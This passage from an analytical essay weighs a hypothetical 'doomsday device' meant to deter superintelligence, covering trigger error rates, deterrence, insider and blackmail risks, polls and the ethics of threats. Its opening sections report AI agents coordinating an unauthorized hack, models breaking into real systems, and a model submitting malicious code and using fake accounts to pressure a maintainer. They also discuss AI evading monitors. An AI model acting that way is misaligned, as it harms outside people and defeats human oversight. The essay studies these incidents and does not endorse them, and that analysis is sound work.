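The largest case was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing thousands of agents on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that uses METR's data, counts roughly 700 participants among 1,206 agents. At least twenty questioned whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any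 of them tried.

In other cases, human mistakes made the break-ins possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests, leaving the models online. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini broke into three companies. Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that a security firm had apparently set up that test incorrectly too, and that Gemini reportedly took no information.

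In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

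Whether these incidents would have set off a doomsday device depends on how its designers worded the trigger. Any of them could have ended the world if the trigger was an attack on outside computers or software, although none is known to have killed anyone. A trigger that required mass deaths would have missed them all, including the one in which 700 agents worked together on a break-in.

If designers exempted AI systems that believe they are taking part in an exercise, the trigger might fail to respond to a dangerous one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the British test in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated too, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies'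 models behaved similarly. The researchers advise treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation. Without the exemption, however, a badly configured test could set off the device and end the world.

The device would also have to detect the attack. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's abilities.

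Developers often use one AI to monitor another's actions and written reasoning (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In pre-release tests of models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). A monitor would also find little in an AI that plans to behave well until it is strong enough to win.

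Requiring all three signs together would prevent some false triggers, but fewer than one might expect, because the systems that use the most computing power also tend to be the most capable, and companies and governments put the most capable systems through hacking tests. Mythos 5 would probably have shown all three signs in July.

### False alarms when real danger is rare

Even a very accurate trigger would fire mostly by mistake if dangerous systems were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that developers carry out 1,000 large training runs a year, that one run every 20 years produces a dangerous AI, and that the trigger fires by mistake on 0.1 percent of harmless runs. It would produce about one false alarm a year, or 20 for every true one. The chance of getting through the first year without a false alarm would be about 37 percent.

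To make false triggers as rare as true ones, the designers would have to limit mistakes to one in every 20,000 harmless runs. At 1,000 runs a year, it would take 20 years just to observe the trigger on that many.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how large the problem can be in practice. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, so the first scan had flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for every real incident.

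The first scan was meant to flag too much, and the second review made the results useful. Searching in stages is a sensible way to look for something rare, provided nobody does anything irreversible after the first stage. A world-ending tripwire could also have several stages, but the last one would still have to be almost perfect and finish before the AI could interfere.

### When the device would save lives

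The argument for the device assumes that a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone and that the device would never fire unless one had been built. A fuller comparison treats both assumptions as uncertain. Let *a* be the yearly chance that somebody builds an AI above the limit if the device doesn't exist, and *b* the yearly chance if it does. Let *d* be the chance that such an AI would kill everyone, and *f* the yearly chance of a false trigger.

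Without the device, the yearly chance that everyone dies is *a* × *d*. If the device always works, everyone dies whenever somebody builds the AI anyway and whenever there is a false trigger, which for small chances comes to about *b* + *f*. The device therefore helps only if

*b* + *f* < *a* × *d*

The result depends heavily on *d*. Suppose, for illustration, that the device cuts the yearly chance of someone building the AI from 10 percent to 2 percent, which would be a remarkable success.

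| Chance that the AI kills everyone (*d*) | Yearly risk without the device (*a* × *d*) | False-trigger rate (*f*) must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 3% |
| 30% | 3% | 1% |
| 15% | 1.5% | No rate is low enough |

If *d*, the chance that the AI would kill everyone, is 15 percent, a device that stops four out of five builders does more harm than good even if it never fires by mistake. The fifth builder sets it off and everyone dies, whereas without the device humanity would have had an 85 percent chance of surviving that builder's AI. The device lowers the risk only if the share of builders it stops is larger than the chance that the AI would have spared humanity. Somebody who puts *d* at 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of researchers, would need it to stop more than 95 percent of builders. That survey also counted permanent disempowerment, so the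 figure for extinction alone could be lower.

The trigger in the earlier example, with 1,000 runs a year and a 0.1 percent error rate, would have an *f* of about 63 percent. To meet the 3 percent limit in the table, the designers would have to cut the error rate to about 3 runs in 100,000.

A device that disabled technology would pass much more easily. If each firing killed a tenth of humanity and reliably stopped the AI, the expected deaths with the device would be a tenth as large. With *d* at 15 percent and the other numbers unchanged, it would save lives on average as long as false triggers stayed below 13 percent a year. Vermeer's doubts about electromagnetic pulses and internet shutdowns are a reason to question whether the device would reliably stop the AI. People would also be less afraid of it, so *b* would probably be higher.

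### How the risk grows with time

A small yearly chance of a false trigger adds up if the device stays in place for decades. At 1 percent a year, the device has about a 10 percent chance of firing by mistake within ten years and about a 26 percent chance within thirty.

A device that lowers the yearly risk can still raise the total risk over time. If *a* is 10 percent, *b* is 2 percent, *d* is 50 percent and *f* is 1 percent, the yearly risk is 3 percent with the device and 5 percent without it. But suppose the first superintelligence either kills everyone or makes the world safe from later ones. The total risk without the device can then never exceed 50 percent, while the risk with it keeps growing for as long as the device is switched on.

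After ten years, the chance that everyone has died is about 26 percent with the device and 33 percent without it. After thirty years, it is about 60 percent with the device and 48 percent without it. The two are equal after about eighteen years. If each new AI instead brought a separate danger, the chance after thirty years would still be lower with the device, at 60 percent compared with 79 percent without it. So someone who expects the first superintelligence to be decisive has reason to want the device only for a limited time, and only if people use that time to make AI safer.

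Nobody could learn the real value of *f* from a short quiet period. The Soviet Union and Russia have apparently had Perimeter for some 40 years without an accidental firing. If the yearly chance of an accidental firing were 7.5 percent, the chance of going 40 years without one would be slightly under 5 percent. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore shows only that the rate is probably below about 7.5 percent. A rate of 7.5 percent would be too high for every row of the table except the top one, and would give a device about a 90 percent chance of firing by mistake within 30 years.

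The true rate for Perimeter may be far lower, but it would take about 100 quiet years to show in this way that the rate was below 3 percent, and about 300 to show that it was below 1 percent. The comparison also favors the proposed device, because Perimeter was designed to require confirmed nuclear explosions before it could launch, has human operators, and may have been switched off most of the time.

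### Whom the threat would deter

Even if engineers could build a trigger that responded only to an AI that really would kill everyone, and so never destroyed the world over a safe system, it would deter hardly anybody.

If a doomsday device fired only when a superintelligence would have killed everyone anyway, it would give a company's managers no new reason not to build one. If they expect the superintelligence to kill everyone, they already have the strongest possible reason to stop. If they are sure that it is safe, they expect the device not to fire. If they put the danger at 20 percent, their chance of death is 20 percent with or without the device. Confident managers would worry only if they thought the detector might be wrong about their system, so the threat would depend on the errors that the designers were trying to remove.

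A doomsday device might deter a few builders, such as a dictator who expects an AI to kill his enemies and obey him, because the device would kill him too. But most of the builders people worry about have no such plan and think their system will probably turn out well.

A trigger based on capability would deter those builders because, although they may believe their system is safe, they know it is powerful and that switching it on would mean certain death. For the managers who put the danger at 20 percent, the risk would rise to 100 percent. If their estimate was right and they went ahead anyway, four times out of five the device would destroy a world that the AI would have left alone. A trigger based on computing power has the same effect, since it also fires whether or not the system is safe.

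Supporters can reasonably reply that the people most likely to build a superintelligence are those who most underestimate the danger, so a builder's confidence is poor evidence that the system is safe. If the true danger is close to 100 percent and the builders think it is close to zero, a capability-based trigger would frighten the right people, and very few of the systems that set it off would have been safe. But the device's owners would have to be sure enough of their own estimate to stake everyone's life on it, even though the builders are also sure of theirs.

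The device would also fail to deter anyone who thought it was a bluff, expected to evade its sensors, or did not mind dying. Each such person raises *b*, and just one of them could set off the device and kill everybody.

### Blackmail, theft and insiders

Once the device worked, anyone who could build the forbidden AI could end the world, and could demand money or territory for not doing so. This threat might be surprisingly cheap to make. If the device used the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, a thousand H100 chips, each carrying out about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would cross the limit in about a month, even if the resulting AI was neither dangerous nor useful. The chips would cost about $30 million at the 2025 price given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, whereas Kahn put the price of his machine at $10 billion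 or more.

Governments could stop a blackmailer by finding the chips and sending police or inspectors before the run was finished, as the treaty intends. But if they could do that reliably, they could also stop everyone else who broke the limit, and they would have little need for the device. The device would mainly be useful if its owners had sensors good enough to prove a violation but no milder way to respond. That might happen if the violator was a nuclear power that refused all inspections, but such a country would also be the most likely to try to counter the device.

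A blackmailer could fake evidence of a training run instead of carrying one out. The trigger would react to sensor readings, so a false reading from a hacked data centre might set it off just as a real run would. The hacker might also be an AI in a badly configured test. Mythos 5 wrongly reasoned that real people were part of an exercise, and a similar agent could reach the device's network and mistake it for part of the test.

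Thieves who stole the device's software and access codes could set it off, or study how the trigger measured an AI and then train one that it would not detect. Karnofsky writes that AI companies could find it hard to protect their models from determined thieves, who may have help from insiders, and that doing so might take a lot of planning. The device would need at least that much protection for as long as it existed.

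Insiders would be a danger even without thieves. Suppose that 1,000 people maintain the device and its sensors, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of deliberately setting it off. Together they add about 1 percentage point a year to *f*, which in the table uses up a third of the margin when *d* is 50 percent and all of it when *d* is 30 percent. These numbers are invented, and requiring several people to act together would lower the risk. But that rule is harder to apply to an automatic device, because someone who can alter its software or sensors doesn't need to give an order.

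An insider could also secretly disable the device to let his own country's AI project proceed. Other countries would suspect this, especially if one government had built the device, and would find the threat less credible. They could ask to have their own people monitor the device, but that would create more insiders.

### Making the device both unstoppable and correctable

UK AISI's response to the British testing incident is an example of how mistakes are normally corrected. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By 1 October, about two months after its report on the incident, it could resume most of its work.

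The owners of a doomsday device could do something similar only if they kept the power to switch it off, but a builder could then expect them to use that power. Schelling saw the same difficulty in threats between governments. It is worse here because the designers are much less likely to get the rule right the first time.

A possible compromise is to add a delay. With 30 days between the alarm and the firing, investigators could inspect the data centre. They would probably catch faulty sensors and misconfigured tests, which would greatly reduce *f*. They might not be able to settle whether an unfamiliar system was above the limit, since researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure what much of their evidence meant even though the two organizations were cooperating. Somebody would also need the power to cancel the firing, or the investigation would make no difference. The AI's builder would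 use the 30 days to press that person to cancel, and a real superintelligence would use them to look for a way to disarm the device.

An expiry date would limit the total risk of a false trigger, and the calculation above suggests setting it well before the eighteenth year. Builders might prepare their projects and wait for the date to pass, but the delay would still be useful if researchers learned to make AI safe in the meantime.

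The owners could also promise to revise the limit only once a year and never during an alarm. This would let them keep up with new training methods without giving builders much hope of a last-minute change. It would not help with a false trigger, because the owners would learn of the error only after the alarm had begun.

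## Public opinion and the moral objections

Nobody knows whether a doomsday device would save lives, and some people would reject it even if it would. It is unclear how many, because apparently no pollster has asked the public about a doomsday device against AI. The most direct evidence is Kahn's recollection that nearly everyone he briefed rejected his machine. The other evidence is indirect and comes from polls about restraining AI and experiments about nuclear weapons.

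### Polls on slowing and banning AI

In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll covered 2,140 people from a randomly recruited panel, so it should represent the country fairly well. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63 percent, for February.

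Fewer polls cover superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. The firm defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent of respondents opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

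Opposition of this kind doesn't necessarily mean support for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies, including a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

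| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Voters preferred the ban to no regulation, and safety standards to the ban, both by wide margins. The AI Policy Institute concludes that they were rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for a ban. Its respondents came from opt-in online panels, which are less reliable than random samples, but sampling problems are unlikely to explain a 45-point gap.

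If most voters prefer safety standards to a temporary ban, few would probably choose a threat to kill them and their families, though this is an inference. The angry reaction to Yudkowsky's much milder proposal for airstrikes also suggests this, although people who argue on social media are not a representative sample.

Of the likely voters surveyed, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, which is the survey item that sounds most like a doomsday device. The question did not specify a mechanism, but respondents presumably imagined a switch that would turn off the AI without killing them.

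Other polls suggest that people would dislike an automatic trigger. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 75 percent of 1,976 adults thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Rocco's *New Poll*, which covers a poll from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the same percentage for people who want meaningful human judgment in decisions about lethal force. Both questions were about AI making military decisions, though, and a trigger that only counted computing operations would not need AI.

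A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, but a majority expected somebody to develop superhuman AI anyway. People who want restraint but don't expect to get it may become more willing to consider desperate measures such as threats. But people can want AI restrained without accepting every means of restraining it, just as they can want less crime without supporting the death penalty for theft.

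### Experiments on nuclear weapons

Much of the public would accept mass killing in some circumstances. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started. Sixty percent would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers (Stanford News, 2017). In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, they concluded that Americans had apparently not developed a moral taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing noncombatants.

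In an earlier experiment, which the two published with Daryl Press in 2013, respondents considered a strike to destroy an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory. Support for a nuclear strike rose as its chance of success improved relative to that of a conventional strike. Many respondents seemed to judge nuclear weapons by whether they would work.

The survey results are a poor guide to whether people would accept a doomsday device. A supporter of the device could argue that people who would kill 2 million civilians to save 20,000 soldiers might threaten far more to save all of humanity. But the respondents were considering bombing a country that had attacked theirs, to save their own soldiers, while a doomsday device would threaten the respondents themselves. Sagan warned against applying the results directly even to North Korea, which could retaliate against American troops and allies, according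 to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. They apply even less to a weapon that would certainly kill Americans.

Attitudes can also change over time. In a 2015 poll on what the United States should have done to Japan in 1945, 14.4 percent of Americans opposed using any atomic bomb, about three times the earlier share, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. Another 31.6 percent favoured a demonstration, and 28.5 percent supported dropping both bombs, as President Truman did.

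*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested automatic nuclear threats in experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries against certain military actions to help Estonia. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read a vague threat or an explicit nuclear threat that either people or an automated system would carry out.

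All three studies gave some evidence that the automated threat was more believable or more effective than the explicit threat with people in control, though the results were inconsistent. The public also thought automation made an accidental nuclear launch more likely, but the politicians did not. Compared with the vague threat, the automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending.

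These results support Schelling's view that giving up control can make a threat more credible. They also suggest that people threatened in this way may want to arm themselves, as Kahn expected the Soviets to do if the United States built his machine. But the participants were judging a foreign government's threat to use ordinary nuclear weapons. The experiments don't show whether they would let their own government build such a system, and Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are no reason to adopt one.

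### Threatening people who have no say

A doomsday device would put billions of people in danger to influence the few who might build a superintelligence. Most of the people endangered have no control over AI research and have never agreed to the threat. The theologian Paul Ramsey made a similar objection to nuclear deterrence. He imagined that drivers had become careful because each had a baby tied to the front bumper, and argued that using babies this way would be wrong even if none were hurt.

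Supporters can reply that a threat to retaliate can prevent a serious offence without harming anyone, a point the philosopher Gregory Kavka made in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). This reply is stronger for AI than for Ramsey's example, in which the babies were safe until somebody tied them to the cars. If a superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, people are already in danger, and the device might reduce that danger.

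A surgeon who makes the same case for a risky operation asks for the patient's consent. Nobody could ask eight billion people, so a supporter of the device might argue that they would agree if they understood the danger. That is plausible for people who share the owners' estimates, provided the device lowers their total risk of death. People who think superintelligence will probably turn out well would have good reason to refuse, but the device would threaten them too.

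Supporters can also point out that AI companies are already risking everyone's lives without permission. This complaint has some force, since most voters in the Bryson Gillette survey opposed what the companies are trying to build. But the fact that people were exposed to one danger without their consent does not mean they have agreed to a second.

Future generations cannot consent either, and a device that killed everyone would prevent them from ever existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of people, because the survivors could rebuild civilization. An AI that killed everyone would do future generations the same harm, so this concern supports the device if it makes extinction less likely and counts against it otherwise. It also gives people a strong reason to prefer a device that disables technology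 to one that destroys the world, even if the milder threat deters fewer AI builders.

### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Many people believe that killing is worse than failing to prevent a death. On that view, a government that tries and fails to stop a deadly AI has done less wrong than one whose own device kills everybody. Someone who judges actions only by their results would see no moral difference between the two if the number of deaths and their likelihood were the same.

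Supporters could argue that the AI's builder, who knew about the device and set it off anyway, would be the one who caused the deaths. Alexander's (1980) paper on the ethics of punishment, *The Doomsday Machine*, offers some support for this argument by separating preventing crimes from giving criminals what they deserve. He argued that preventive punishment is more like locking a door or putting valuables in a safe, so people might need to reconsider the rule that a punishment must be proportional to the crime.

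Nino (1986), in *Does Consent Override*, considered thieves who set off a fatal device while stealing, and concluded that they had caused their own deaths. He relied on the principle that the cause of a result is the voluntary act closest to it. In ordinary self-defence that act is the defender's choice to strike back, but when the device is automatic it is the thief's own act.

By this reasoning, a laboratory that knowingly switched on a forbidden AI would cause the device to fire. But the thief dies because of his own choice, while nearly everyone killed by the doomsday device would have made no such choice. Blaming the laboratory also doesn't clear the owners, who deliberately arranged for its offence to kill all those people. If a faulty sensor set off the device, there would be no offender to blame, and the last voluntary act would probably be the owners' decision to switch it on.

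### Kavka's paradox of deterrence

Kavka's 1978 paper describes a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its leaders know that retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and the fallout might destroy the human race. But they fear that the enemy would discover a bluff through spies or leaks, so the threat will work only if they intend to carry it out.

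Most people accept what Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. If a man plans a murder and his victim dies of a heart attack first, the man seems as bad as a murderer. The principle implies that it is wrong for the country's leaders to intend to retaliate. Yet if they form the intention, they will probably prevent a catastrophe and never have to kill anyone.

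Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. An intention usually matters because of the act it leads to, but one meant to deter also affects what other people do. If it succeeds, the intended act never happens.

Kavka found that this leads to a second difficulty. A good and rational leader would know there were decisive reasons not to retaliate after an attack, and so could not sincerely intend to. To form the intention, the leader would have to become a worse person, perhaps through re-education that made revenge seem more important than innocent lives. Kavka thought morality might sometimes require this, but found the conclusion hard to accept and said he saw no entirely satisfactory solution.

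Other philosophers disagreed about whether justifying a threat also justifies carrying it out. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, wrote that Kavka and David Lewis treated the two as separate moral questions, whereas he and David Gauthier thought that carrying out a legitimate threat needed no further justification. If Dworkin and Gauthier are right, a government entitled to threaten the world with a doomsday device would also be entitled to let it fire after deterrence had failed. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt that the threat was legitimate.

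Kenny's *The Logic of Deterrence* distinguishes two groups who defend nuclear deterrence. One group thinks some uses of the weapons might be legitimate, while the other believes every use would be wrong. Kenny agreed that one could imagine legitimate uses, such as intercepting missiles or attacking submarines. A device that can only destroy the world has no such uses, so its supporters would have to defend the threat without defending any use of the device.

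### A device that leaves no later choice

An automatic device avoids part of the paradox. Kavka noted that a defender could hand the decision to a machine programmed to retaliate. The owners would have no later decision to make, so they would not need to intend to kill anyone, and good people could build the device without first corrupting themselves. The moral question is then whether they should build it and switch it on.

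Kavka distinguished deliberately risking a killing from risking a deliberate killing. A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger deliberately risks a killing, because the driver might cause a fatal accident. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang risks a deliberate killing, because he might later choose to kill. The device's owners seem more like the driver, since nobody will choose to kill anyone later, and the comparison is fair if a false trigger sets the device off. But if it fires because somebody has built the forbidden AI, the deaths are not accidental, because the owners designed it to cause them.

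Kavka's argument also has conditions that would be hard for the device to meet. It applies only if the threat is probably necessary and very likely to work. The threatened harm must be about as large as the harm the threat prevents, or smaller, and there must be only a small risk of doing something that is always wrong, such as deliberately killing innocent people.

A doomsday device is unnecessary if a treaty or sabotage could stop the AI, and it is not very likely to work if even one builder is likely to ignore it. The harm it threatens is comparable to the harm from the AI only if the AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Otherwise, the device threatens certain death in response to possible death. Someone could therefore accept Kavka's argument for nuclear deterrence and still reject a doomsday device.

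In *Devil's Bargains*, his reply to Kavka, Lewis raised the practical objections that forming a deterrent intention might be too risky or unlikely to succeed, and that there might be better ways to dissuade the other side. *Deterrence and Deontology* similarly suggests that people who oppose nuclear deterrence would still oppose it even if they gave up the argument that it is wrong because using the weapons would be wrong. Opponents of the doomsday device would probably still object too, because the danger of an accident is reason enough to reject it, whatever its owners intend.

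### The 1996 opinion on nuclear threats

International law connects threats and actions more closely than Kavka did. The United Nations General Assembly asked its main court, the International Court of Justice, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), which does not bind governments, the court reasoned that if a particular use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too.

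In 1996, the International Court of Justice found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether this would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the court's president decided it with a casting vote.

A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might rely on that exception, but the exception concerns a state trying to survive, and a doomsday device would destroy the state that owned it. It would also kill people in countries that had threatened nobody. The International Court of Justice treated the protection of civilians as a basic principle that applies to all kinds of weapons, so a government could not escape the objection by building a non-nuclear device.

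### The unilateralist's curse

If several governments or groups could each build a doomsday device, any one of them could put the whole world in danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this kind of problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. The more people who can act alone, the more likely someone is to act by mistake, even if everyone means well.

Suppose building the device would be a mistake and 20 governments could build it. Each studies the question carefully and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one builds the device is about 64 percent. The others cannot cancel that decision by not building one, so the outcome depends on the government that most overestimates the device's benefits.

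If several laboratories could build a superintelligence, the most reckless of them would have power over everyone. Supporters can therefore present the device as a remedy for a problem that already exists. This is a good reason to restrain laboratories, but a device meant to take that power away would give it to the most frightened government instead.

Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing that none would build a device without the approval of most of the others. That would stop a single government from acting alone on a mistaken judgment, but it would not give ordinary people a say. Governments that could agree on something so extreme could probably also agree on inspections and limits on AI.

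### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some people who study long-term risks believe that AI could cause something worse than extinction, such as keeping enormous numbers of conscious beings in severe suffering for a very long time. They call these suffering risks, or "s-risks". If they are right, a device that failed to deter the AI's builder might still do some good by destroying the AI before it caused that suffering.

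This is a serious reply to the claim that firing the device can never help anyone. Suppose that a new AI has an 84 percent chance of leading to a good future, a 15 percent chance of killing everyone, and a 1 percent chance of causing extreme suffering. Count a good future as 1 and extinction as 0. If the suffering counts as −100, the expected value of letting the AI run is

0.84 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.16

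Extinction would then be the better choice, even though the AI would probably turn out well. If the suffering counted as −50, the expected value would be 0.34, and destroying the world would be a terrible mistake. Nobody knows how to measure either the probability or the weight accurately enough to know which case applies.

The argument could also justify destroying the world immediately, if someone expected superintelligence to arrive soon and the average result to be worse than extinction. Most supporters of deterrence would presumably reject that conclusion, since they want the device so that people can go on living.

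The device would also have to recognize the danger in time. A device that responds only to deaths, like the switches proposed online, would not fire if the AI kept everyone alive in misery. In the example above, a device that fired as soon as somebody built a powerful AI would destroy a good future 84 times out of 100. Some people might accept that gamble for themselves, but the device would impose it on everyone else too.
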